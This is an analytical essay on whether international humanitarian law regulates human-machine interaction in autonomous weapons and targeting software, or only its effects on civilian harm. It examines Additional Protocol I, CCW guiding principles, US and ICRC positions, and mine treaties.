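# Does international humanitarian law regulate human-machine interaction as such, or only its effects on civilian harm?

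## The law of attack and the people and machines that carry it out

International humanitarian law (IHL), which soldiers often call the law of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict fight. It comes from treaties, chiefly the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols, and from custom, which is practice that states follow because they accept it as law. Most of it dates from before software played much part in choosing targets. For more than a decade, diplomats have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that select and strike targets on their own. Much of the discussion has concerned human-machine interaction, which covers every point at which people shape, direct, supervise or rely on a machine, from design to use. States disagree about whether IHL regulates that interaction as such or only the resulting attack. The answer determines whether a state can break the law simply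 by giving an operator a screen that nobody could understand.

### The rules and whom they bind

IHL binds states, the other parties to a conflict (such as organised armed groups) and individuals, but not machines. Hardly anyone disputes this. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the Group of Governmental Experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), includes a line to that effect. It is therefore imprecise to ask whether a weapon "can comply with proportionality", because the duty to comply belongs to the commander who launches it.

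In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) drew on states' proposals and a workshop of 27 legal experts. They found that states appeared to agree that no treaty or customary rule prohibits people from using autonomous functions to support the judgements an attack requires. States also widely agreed that such reliance has limits, but they did not agree on where those limits lie.

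These judgements come mostly from Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies the main rules on attacks. It begins with the rule of distinction, which requires a party to direct its operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Those last words matter a good deal for machines because an object's status can change. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops to the front is a military objective while it carries them, but ordinarily is no longer one the next day.

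Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and tactics with a view to avoiding or minimising civilian harm. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

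| Rule | What it demands of an attacker | Additional Protocol I | Customary rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives | Arts 48, 51(2), 52 | 1, 7 |
| No indiscriminate attacks | Aim at a specific military objective, with a weapon whose effects the attacker can limit | Art. 51(4)–(5) | 11–13 |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | Art. 51(5)(b) | 14 |
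| Precautions | Verify, choose means with care, cancel or suspend when necessary | Art. 57 | 15–19 |
| Fighters out of action | Do not attack those who are surrendering, captured or incapacitated | Art. 41 | 47 |

The right-hand column lists customary rules because custom can bind states that the treaty does not. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025, but the United States had signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Türkiye had not signed. The rule numbers come from a study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to promote and strengthen IHL.

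The last row of the table shows that these rules are meant to prevent more than civilian harm. A soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unconscious or too badly wounded to defend himself, is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack him so long as he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. Article 41 covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or "in the circumstances, should" recognise, as being in that condition, so failing to notice is not an automatic excuse. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper first published in October 2025, points out that a soldier putting down a rifle to raise his hands and a soldier about to shoulder one may look much alike to a sensor. States also disagree about the white flag, which some treat as surrender and others only as a wish to talk.

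### Care and outcome

Lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct from obligations of result. Suppose a driver hires a car and promises to drive it carefully and return it by noon on Friday. The promise to return it on time is an obligation of result, so he breaks it if he brings the car back on Saturday, however hard he tried. The promise to drive carefully is an obligation of conduct. He breaks it if he reads messages at the wheel, even on an empty road, and he keeps it if he is paying full attention when a deer jumps out and dents the bonnet.

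Much of the law of attack consists of obligations of conduct, which require care rather than a particular result. One is the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, where "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. A commander who bombs a building without checking available surveillance footage breaches this duty even if the building turns out to be an empty barracks. If the commander checked everything practicable and the attack still killed civilians, there may be no breach of any rule. Proportionality is similar because it depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on the casualty count afterwards. IHL also contains absolute prohibitions, which are closer to obligations of result. For example, a state bound by the ban on blinding laser weapons cannot lawfully use one, however much care it takes.

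IHL therefore regulates how people conduct attacks, not only the harm they cause. The open question is whether working with a machine is itself part of the regulated conduct, or just one of many ways people meet or breach a duty that the law defines without reference to machines.

### Two engagements

This dispute involves both autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends targeting decisions, which a person then makes. In both, the operator works through an interface. *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) defines this as the hardware and software that carry communication between machine and operator.

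A frigate might carry a close-in weapon system, a fast gun that shoots down incoming missiles. In the years before an engagement, engineers write the target profile, a generalised description of what the gun should fire at, such as an object above a certain speed, on a closing course, with a certain radar signature. Testers try out the system, and lawyers review whether the navy can lawfully use it. On entering a strait where she expects an attack, the captain checks the air and sea traffic and activates the gun by ordering it into automatic mode. Some minutes later, the radar picks up an object six kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, which leaves twenty seconds. The object matches the profile. An operator sees a new track on the display, and the gun will fire unless the operator cancels.

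The captain did not approve this shot individually, but approved in advance every shot that the profile might trigger while the gun stayed in automatic mode, without knowing what would trigger one or exactly when. For this reason the ICRC holds that each attack by such a weapon begins at activation, and that the user must judge at that moment whether all the strikes that may follow would be lawful. It acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins. The operator can cancel, but this power is limited. According to an ICRC paper that the CCW (2019) circulated, a person can step in only with enough time and a means of doing so, such as a communication link. An ordinary landmine, which is also an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, has no display or cancel button.

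In a headquarters on land, software might sift drone video, intercepted calls and old intelligence reports, and mark a warehouse as a probable ammunition store with a score of 87 out of 100. People designed this system too, choosing the data, the categories and the score at which a building appears on the list. An analyst switches the software on, but that applies no force to anyone. She reads the display and may or may not open the footage behind the score. A commander approves the strike and picks the bomb. A pilot drops it, unless somebody watching the live picture sees a family in the yard and calls the attack off.

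Human control is formally complete in the warehouse case, because a person takes every decision that the law of attack is concerned with, but the commander's reasons may have come almost entirely from the screen. If the analyst accepts the score because it is usually right, she shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the approval that follows adds little to the software's recommendation. The frigate raises a different worry, because the person at the display has almost no time to think, while the person who does have time has not yet seen the target.

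Most of the diplomacy covers only autonomous weapons. The CCW's expert group has a mandate for them, and the ICRC's position paper expressly excludes decision-support systems. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I applies to the use of both, because it places the duty to verify targets on whoever plans or decides upon an attack, whatever equipment they use.

### Guiding principle (c)

The nearest thing to an agreed statement on human-machine interaction is the set of eleven guiding principles in CCW's *Final report* (2019), which the states parties endorsed. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with the law. States must keep accountability within a human chain of command and determine whether new weapons are lawful. They should also consider security and proliferation,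 assess risks during development, think about how the technology might help uphold the law, avoid describing machines as if they were people, avoid hampering peaceful uses, and regard the CCW as an appropriate forum for this work.

States added the third of these, principle (c), in 2019. GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) listed only the other ten. That report covered the "touch points" between people and machines, from political direction before development, through testing and training, to "use and abort" and assessment after use. It also noted that human responsibility could, as far as possible or feasible, extend to intervening in a weapon's operation where necessary to comply with IHL. Principle (c) does not mention a power to intervene.

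Under guiding principle (c) of the 2019 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems, human-machine interaction "should ensure" that the potential use of these weapons complies with international law, in particular IHL. The interaction "may take various forms" and occur "at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon". When deciding its "quality and extent", states should consider a range of factors, including the operational context and the capabilities of the weapon system as a whole.

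A government that thinks IHL has nothing to prescribe about interfaces can agree to this text without giving up that view. The text treats interaction as a means of achieving compliance and requires no particular form of interaction. If careful design and testing can secure compliance by themselves, interaction at those stages is enough, and nobody needs to sit at a screen during the attack. The text also uses "should", which is the wording of a recommendation.

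A government that thinks the law regulates human-machine interaction itself can also endorse the principle. For such a government the important word is "ensure", because interaction that leaves compliance to chance does not ensure it. The phrase "quality and extent" also makes sense only if interaction can be too poor or too limited. On this reading, the principle restates a requirement already contained in the duty to comply.

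The text does not settle the matter, and its drafting history gives little reason to think it was meant to. Richard Moyes made much the same complaint in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), written for the British non-profit Article 36. Moyes thought the mention of operational context implied that at least some interaction should take place when somebody can take that context into account. But he noted that "operational context" might mean one specific operation or something as broad as use at sea, and he valued the paragraph "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". States also affirmed all eleven principles without prejudice to later discussions, so the principles are weak evidence for or against a legal rule.

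### Three positions

The means-only view is that IHL does not regulate human-machine interaction as such, and that good interaction matters only because it helps people comply. The United States has argued for it at the greatest length. Supporters of this view can accept that an attacker who misreads a cluttered display may fail to verify a target as a result. For them, the breach is the failure to verify, and the display is part of the explanation. Türkiye took a related position on the expert group's final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN (2026) transcript. In another UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate stated that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards beyond existing IHL.

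On the implied-requirement view, the existing rules already require people to understand the system and be able to supervise it, because they could not comply otherwise. The ICRC argues this most directly about understanding. It reasons that users who cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects in the circumstances cannot limit those effects as the law requires, and that using the weapon is then "tantamount to blind firing". This conclusion needs no new treaty, but it depends on how much understanding counts as sufficient.

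The new-rule view holds that states should write explicit requirements for interfaces, understanding or supervision into the law. Because it concerns what the law should become, it is compatible with either of the other views. Someone could accept the means-only account of today's law and want a treaty for that reason. A UN arms conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate one. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition.

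The ICRC holds both the implied-requirement view and the new-rule view. It derives limits on autonomous weapons from existing IHL, and it also wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable ones and require effective human supervision and timely intervention for the rest. These positions are compatible because a treaty can restate existing law. Additional Protocol I, for example, wrote down the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, which was already custom. The ICRC's case for a treaty is partly that developers and users need clarity, and that without it practice may erode existing protections. But some of its proposals seem to go beyond clarification. A working paper from the ICRC (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, but the ICRC's legal argument on that point is that such weapons would pose a significant risk of violations in almost any realistic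 combat, which falls short of showing that every use would be a violation.

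## The argument that interaction matters only as a means of compliance

The United States set out its version of the means-only view in papers for the CCW's expert group from 2018 onwards, and again in a submission to the UN Secretary-General in 2024. It still regards human-machine interaction as important. The fullest of these papers, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), identifies the key issue as whether machines do what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that does so can carry out a lawful plan, and is less likely to cause what the Pentagon calls an "unintended engagement", which might mean killing civilians, hitting friendly forces, or striking an authorised target after the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. Some of these reasons for wanting clear displays and trained operators have nothing to do with law, whereas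 the means-only view is a narrower claim about what IHL requires.

The strongest American wording concerns control, which is only one kind of interaction. In 2018 the United States wrote that control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". In a 2020 statement to the expert group, *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies*, its delegation added that IHL "does not establish a requirement for 'human control' as such".

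The language on human-machine interaction itself is milder. The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) asks the group to elaborate good practices that "can strengthen compliance with IHL". The 2018 paper mentions "novel ethical or policy questions in human-machine interaction" and proposes the law's fundamental principles as a guide to them. Those principles serve as a guide when no more specific rule applies. It is therefore a fair inference, but still an inference, that the United States thinks IHL does not regulate human-machine interaction as such. If the law sets no standard even for control, it is unlikely to set one for screens and training.

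### Six premises

The American argument can be reconstructed as follows.

1. No IHL instrument sets general standards for how people control weapons.
2. The instruments aim at distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions.
3. Control over a weapon is a useful means to those ends and not an end in itself.
4. The right degree of human involvement varies, and less is sometimes better.
5. Technology moves quickly, so codified practice soon goes out of date.
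6. People stay responsible for their decisions to use force, whatever the machine does.

Premises 1 to 3 describe existing law. Premises 4 and 5 are reasons not to add to it, so someone could reject both and still accept the first three. Premise 6 is a response to the worry that autonomous weapons would leave nobody to blame.

The first premise is easier to defend because the United States wrote only that past regulation had not included "broadly applicable" standards for weapon control systems. That is consistent with the mine treaties, which set design rules for one class of weapon. But little follows from the absence of a general standard. Additional Protocol I does not mention binoculars or satellite photographs either, yet an attacker who has them available and ignores them may still have failed to do everything feasible to verify a target.

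The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) makes a further point that would help the argument more. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to "attacks", and on the US reading, merely activating a weapon system might not be one. If so, someone who switches on a gun and watches a screen may not yet be doing anything those rules regulate. The ICRC would disagree, because it considers that an attack begins when the weapon is activated.

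The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is ambiguous because a means can be optional or indispensable. Washing one's hands is only a means of treating patients safely, but a surgeon who skips it before an operation has breached the duty of care, because no careful surgeon would. Calling control a means does not settle which kind it is. In its 2024 submission, the United States quotes with approval the expert group's fairly strong 2023 conclusion that control with regard to weapon systems "is needed to uphold compliance" with IHL. It adds that software and autonomous functions can supply this control, as they already do in many systems. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the slogans suggest. Both sides can say that compliance needs control, but they differ over whether a person has to exercise it during the attack.

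The same submission repeats an analogy from 2017. Whether a rocket engine burns solid or liquid fuel makes no difference under the law of war, which regulates only how people use the rocket, and the type of algorithm that runs a weapon should make no difference either. The analogy is persuasive for algorithms but would be much less so for interfaces, because the choice of fuel does not alter what the person firing the rocket knows about the target, whereas a display often does. The United States itself treats reliance on a machine as legally significant, writing elsewhere in the submission that an operator's ability to rely on a weapon to select and engage targets "entails differences in how IHL applies".

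The United States supports premise 4 with examples. Phalanx (a close-in gun like the frigate's), the Aegis naval system and the Patriot air-defence system can all engage incoming projectiles automatically, far faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

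The collision-avoidance system shows that taking control away from people can serve their intentions, since no pilot wants to fly into a hillside. But the system does not attack anyone, so nobody has to verify a target or weigh harm to bystanders against a military advantage. It is therefore weak evidence about how much human involvement the law of attack requires.

Patriot is a stronger but more awkward example. The 2018 paper cites it as a case where less human involvement may be better, and on the next page draws on studies of Patriot batteries that accidentally shot down friendly aircraft. It concludes from those studies that operator error often causes failures, and that better training and closer adherence to procedure could prevent them. These points are consistent, because a machine may outperform a human gunner and still be dangerous when its crew does not understand it. But this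 means that the amount of human involvement is a separate matter from its quality, and premise 4 is only about the amount.

The law could still set a standard for human involvement even though the amount needed varies. No fixed amount would suit both a naval gun facing a missile and a drone circling over a town, but a standard can vary with the circumstances, as "feasible" does in Article 57.

In 2019, the United States took the point about less human involvement further. It argued that using a reliable autonomous function might itself count as a feasible precaution where it would lower the risk to civilians. The law could then sometimes favour taking people out of the process. This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks IHL already protects human control for its own sake, but not for those who defend human judgement on grounds of dignity and would accept some loss of accuracy.

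The fifth premise is a prediction that standards for human-machine interaction might become obsolete soon after states agree on them, as the United States warned in 2018. It also warned that a weapon too indiscriminate to build today might, with later technology, spare more civilians than the alternatives. It wants states to share their practices and review each weapon before development and again before fielding, instead of codifying standards. The warning applies more to detailed standards than to general ones, since a rule about screen layouts will become outdated sooner than a rule that operators must be able to understand the screen.

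Premise 6 is correct but incomplete. A commander cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software, and in 2020 the United States extended responsibility to designers, developers and the officials who authorise a purchase, each for their own decisions governed by IHL. But we cannot determine who is responsible without knowing what they are responsible for. If the law requires a person at the display only to avoid certain results, that person is responsible for very little. A misleading display makes responsibility even harder to assign, because an operator who reasonably believed it may have done nothing wrong.

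Academic lawyers had reached a similar position before these papers. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that legality mostly depends on how people use them. A weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers might be lawful in a remote desert with no civilians and unlawful on a busy road. On this account, the absence of a person at the trigger is a legal defect only where a person was needed to keep the attack within the rules. Their argument was about whether weapons are lawful rather than about interfaces, but it has the same structure as the American one.

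### American rules on interfaces

The Pentagon has had written rules on interfaces since 2012, whatever position US diplomats take on international law. It issued them that November in its policy on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced. The requirements also appear, with weaker verbs, in texts that the United States has put to other states.

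| Text | Addressed to | What it provides on interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 | US forces | They "shall" be readily understandable to trained operators, give "traceable" feedback on system status, and have clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions |
| US commentaries, 2020 | All states | They "should" do the same |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | US forces | They "will" do the same, except that feedback must be "transparent" |
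| Draft Articles, 2023 | All states | States "should provide" readily understandable interfaces and controls |

The 2023 Directive adds an example of an understandable interface, one that clearly indicates which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. It states that operators need such an interface to make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. The stated aim of these rules is therefore good decisions, and lower civilian casualties are one of the results that should follow.

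These rules bind the American military through its own chain of command, so another state could not invoke them as international law. The Directive also does not cover mines, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Software that only recommends targets, like the program that scored the warehouse, would seem to fall outside the Directive unless it is part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, the interface rules would presumably apply to that software.

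Seven states (Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) proposed the Draft Articles to the expert group in 2023 as an account of how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. In the passages that the United States quoted in 2024, autonomous weapons "must not" be designed to target civilians, and a combatant's reliance on autonomous functions "must" be in good faith and consistent with due diligence. Interfaces come later, under accountability, where the verb changes from "must" to "should". States "should provide" them, together with guidance, training and suitable rules of engagement.

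Drafters who write "must" in one article and "should" in the next generally intend a difference. The articles are a proposal and currently bind nobody, but on a natural reading, a state that endorsed them and then fielded a weapon with an unreadable display would have ignored a recommendation without breaking any rule about displays. The commander who used that weapon might still break the rule on due diligence. The articles therefore fit the means-only view, since they would set a legal duty for the attack but only a recommendation for the equipment.

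However, this advice may come to affect what the law requires, for a reason found in the American papers themselves. In 2020 the United States proposed that lawyers assess states' duties to protect civilians in light of general state practice, including "common standards of the military profession". Those standards change, and if competent armed forces come to regard an understandable display as basic equipment, an attacker who relied on an incomprehensible one will have more trouble showing due care, even though no treaty mentions displays. Good practice in human-machine interaction can thus become part of the standard for judging whether a state has met a legal duty, even if its government denies that the practice is itself legally required.

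### The American position in 2025 and 2026, and its allies

A newer version may have replaced the 2023 Directive by now. In March 2026 the US Congressional Research Service (2026) dated the Directive's latest update to January 2023. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by early September, and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending.

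The memorandum mainly promotes faster adoption of AI, but it also requires that AI in the national security agencies be "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. American policy therefore requires a form of control over all AI in these agencies, including decision-support software. This is consistent with the means-only view, because a government may order its own forces to do more than it thinks the law requires.

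The US position hardly changed in Geneva. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute commentary by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, reports that American representatives told the expert group in March 2025 and again in March 2026 that existing IHL does not require standards such as "context-appropriate human judgment and control". More than 70 states supported a binding standard of that kind at the 2026 session. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

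Officials sometimes describe the policy in stronger terms than its text supports. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, NOTUS quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when US forces use autonomous capabilities. Yet the Directive provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. In 2018 the United States said its requirements on human judgement reflected "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" that are programmed to make targeting "decisions".

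It is harder to say which other governments hold the means-only view. In March 2026 ThePrint carried a Reuters report that Russia, like the United States, opposes new binding instruments because it thinks existing law suffices. But a government could oppose a treaty for that reason and still hold the implied-requirement view, if it thinks existing law suffices because that law already requires understanding and supervision.

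Sponsoring the Draft Articles does not show that a state accepts this argument either. The United Kingdom was a sponsor, yet according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British defence doctrine uses the term "meaningful human control", which the United States avoids. Türkiye's statement in September 2026 that references to control and judgement set no new legal standards comes closer to the argument, but it leaves open what the existing standards require.

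### Two operators

Suppose two operators in different headquarters use the same software. Each receives the same recommendation, that a lorry in a walled yard is probably a rocket launcher. Each has authority to approve a strike, has ten minutes to decide, and can open footage of the yard with one click. Nobody else has checked the target.

The first operator reads the display, which clearly shows why the software flagged the lorry and how often it has mistaken farm machinery for launchers. She opens the footage, sees launch tubes under a tarpaulin, checks for people nearby, and approves. The second presses "approve" after two seconds, as he does with every recommendation. Both lorries turn out to be rocket launchers, and no civilian is hurt in either strike.

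IHL treats these two operators differently even though the effects are identical, so it does not regulate human-machine interaction only through its effects on civilian harm. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I required each of them to do everything feasible to verify the target. She did so, but he did nothing, although he had ten minutes and could have checked with a click. He therefore broke the rule before the bomb left the aircraft.

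The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reaches the same result. In 2019 it discussed machines that inform a decision to strike, such as radar that locates the source of incoming shells so that artillery can fire back. In its view, relying on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective is lawful if it is consistent with "due regard" to reduce the risk to civilians. Three factors matter in particular: an understanding of how accurately and consistently the machine avoids mistaking civilian objects for military ones, whether the operator gives its assessment appropriate weight relative to other information, and how urgent the decision is.

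The United States illustrated the test with two cases. If false alarms are very rare, intelligence reports support the machine's output and combat is under way, it seems reasonable to rely on the machine and strike. If false alarms are common, the context contradicts the machine's output and there is no hurry, it seems unreasonable to strike at once without looking for more information. The operator who approved by reflex falls between these cases, because nothing contradicted the software. But he looked at no other information, so he could not have known that or weighed the recommendation against anything else, and he could not claim urgency.

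Whether a quick approval is lawful depends on the details. The United States points out that not every member of a command has to perform every duty, so the approval might be lawful if an analyst had already verified the lorry. It might also be lawful if the lorry were about to fire and there was no time to watch the footage. The example still shows that a person can breach the law of attack through the way he uses a machine, even if no civilians are harmed.

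A defender of the means-only view can reasonably reply that reflexive approval is wrongful because it is risky. The second operator was merely lucky on the day in question, and across a thousand recommendations he will kill people whom the first would have spared. On this view, the law is still concerned only with civilian harm, but that includes expected as well as actual harm.

This is probably the best version of the view, and it fits the American wording about reducing "the risk of harm". But adopting it means giving up the claim that only effects matter, because an operator breaches the rule by his conduct, judged by what he could have known and done at the time. "Civilian harm" is also too narrow a description of what the rules guard against, since they protect a soldier who has surrendered as well.

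American lawyers accept the mirror image of the example too. The United States proposed in 2020 that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or equipment malfunctions "is not a violation of IHL as such". Suppose the careful operator approves her strike, a fin on the bomb jams through no fault of anybody's, and the bomb kills a family two streets away. If the attack satisfies the other rules, including proportionality, the possibilities are these:

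| | No civilian is hurt | An accident kills civilians |
|---|---|---|
| The operator makes every feasible check | No breach | No breach from the deaths alone |
| The operator approves by reflex although a check was feasible | Breach of the duty to verify | The same breach, with worse consequences |

The legal answer changes with the operator's conduct, which varies down each column, but not with the harm, which varies across each row.

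People may overlook the bottom-left box because hardly anyone investigates a strike that went well. Criminal law adds to the impression that only harm matters. Additional Protocol I makes most unlawful attacks "grave breaches", which states must prosecute, only when the attacker acts wilfully and causes death or serious injury. Software may make breaches that cause no harm easier to find. The United States recommends automatic system logs to help investigations, and a log could show that an officer approved forty recommendations in two minutes.

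The example also clarifies what "as such" means. A law against holding a telephone while driving regulates telephones as such, and a driver who holds one breaks it however well he steers. A law against careless driving does not regulate telephones as such, because it does not mention them. A driver who reads messages at the wheel still breaks that law, but the prosecutor has to prove carelessness, using the telephone as evidence.

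On the means-only view, the law of attack works like the careless-driving law. The second operator's offence is failing to verify, and his two-second approval is how he committed it. This seems right about the wording of Article 57. But the claim that IHL does not regulate interaction "as such" is then quite modest, because IHL still regulates some interaction in general terms. Human-machine interaction, in the broad sense that diplomats use, includes relying on a machine, and by Washington's own account IHL sets conditions on when a combatant may do that.

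### Judgement and control

In 2018 the United States explained why it prefers to speak of human judgement rather than control. It argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon's recommendations might have meaningful control over every aspect of the weapon but exercise "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". Conversely, automating basic tasks may reduce operators' control but improve their judgement by giving them more time to understand the wider situation. The US Directive on autonomy in weapon systems accordingly requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not set a minimum level of control.

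The distinction is useful because the second operator would satisfy a treaty that required only that a human press the button. Some who favour control accept that the word needs further definition. At the expert group's 2025 session, the non-profit Article 36 called phrases like "meaningful human control" an "overarching shorthand" and said states must give them substance through more specific obligations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

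In drawing the distinction, though, the United States concedes that a process with a person in it can be defective even when the machine works and the target is real, and that the defect lies in how the person engaged with the machine's output. That concession alone could be about policy, but the United States also holds that "the commander must make the legal judgments required by IHL", and Mako and Al-Thani list among the recurring American arguments that existing law already requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions. If the law requires a judgement and the commander receives information through a screen, the screen has to show enough to support that judgement. Supporters of the implied-requirement view need little more than that to begin their argument.

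The concession is limited because "appropriate" has no stated lower bound. Mako and Al-Thani worry that appropriate judgment could become a formality under pressure, and they cite accounts from Gaza of operators who spent about twenty seconds on each target that Israel's Lavender system generated. The 2023 Directive goes beyond weapon design by directing personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with AI, but it also doesn't specify how much is appropriate.

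More importantly, a person can make the required judgement early, as the frigate captain did. The distinction between judgement and control does not imply that someone must be able to reconsider that judgement when a track appears.

This may be why the word "human" has caused so much argument in Geneva. In September 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach it to both "judgment" and "control" in the draft text. If "control" stands alone, a state could adopt the American reading of 2024, under which software can exercise that control. If the control must be human, the frigate's captain can no longer cite the gun's programming as the control the law requires. She has to show what she, or somebody under her command, was in a position to do.

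## Mine treaties and weapons reviews as rules about design

The American premise that IHL has no broadly applicable standards for controlling weapons leaves room for narrower ones, and treaties on mines are a good place to look for them. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a mine may explode months after the person who laid it has gone, when somebody steps on it or a ship touches it. States have made treaties about mines since 1907. One of the CCW's Protocols covers mines and requires soldiers to guard some of them, although the United States also denied in 2018 that the CCW or any of its Protocols aims to increase human control for its own sake.

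### Contact mines at sea

The *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (Hague Convention VIII, 1907) begins with three design rules. Nobody may lay a drifting contact mine unless it is built to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target. Parties whose mines did not yet meet these rules promised to convert them as soon as possible. The United States ratified the convention in 1909, so it has accepted at least one treaty in which a weapon's lawfulness depends on what the weapon does after human control ends.

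In *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Docherty (2018), speaking for Human Rights Watch, took the one-hour rule to suggest that sea mines are unacceptably dangerous without human control. That is a fair reading for drifting mines, since the hour starts when control is lost. But Docherty described the rule as covering all sea mines, and Article 1 applies it only to drifting ones. An anchored mine could sit unattended off a naval base for months, ready to sink whatever touched it, and still satisfy Article 1 if it would become harmless when its cable broke.

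Article 3 requires a state that uses anchored mines to take every possible precaution for the safety of peaceful shipping and to do its utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If the mines "cease to be under surveillance", the state must notify shipowners of the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. If the drafters had thought the law required human control for its own sake, they would probably not have let a state respond to losing it by notifying shipowners. According to the preamble, their purpose was to protect peaceful navigation as far as possible.

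The convention is also a weak precedent, because it applies only when every belligerent in a war is a party. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of its later history, finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, although it has influenced customary law. According to the study, the convention also effectively excludes modern influence mines, which react without contact to signals such as a ship's magnetic field or noise. This supports the American warning that technology overtakes written standards. However, the outdated word is "contact", which describes a firing mechanism, and the phrase about ceasing to control a mine would still fit an influence mine.

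### Self-destruction or a guard

The CCW's main treaty on landmines, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), is far more exact. Its Technical Annex requires manufacturers to design remotely delivered anti-personnel mines so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up feature that deactivates it, typically when a battery runs out. Together, the two must leave no more than one in a thousand activated mines working after 120 days.

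The Protocol does not treat every mine this way. For some, soldiers can do the job of the timer:

| Type of mine | Must it disable itself? | Must soldiers watch the area? |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel, delivered by aircraft, artillery or similar means | Yes | No specific duty |
| Anti-personnel, placed by other means | Yes, unless soldiers guard the area | Yes, if the mine does not disable itself; they must also mark and fence the area, and clear it before leaving |
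| Anti-personnel, spraying fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees | Not during the first 72 hours | Yes, with the unit that placed the mine close by |
| Anti-vehicle, delivered by aircraft, artillery or similar means | To the extent feasible | No specific duty |

The third row comes closest to a rule about human-machine interaction. A patrol that sets up one of these directional mines without a timer or a fence and leaves after a day breaks the Protocol by leaving, even if no civilian comes within ten kilometres. In the earlier driving example, the equivalent is a law against holding a telephone at the wheel rather than one against careless driving. The Protocol also obliges states to train their personnel in proportion to their duties. Together, these rules refute the broad claim that IHL has never regulated how people control weapons.

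The mine rules are much weaker evidence that IHL protects the human role for its own sake. The guard's stated purpose is to keep civilians out. Guards need not understand the fuse or be able to switch the mine off, and for mines scattered from the air, the Protocol requires a reliable timer but no guard. Human control also does not by itself make a device lawful. Article 7 forbids attaching explosive devices to children's toys, whether the device goes off by itself or a soldier fires it by remote control.

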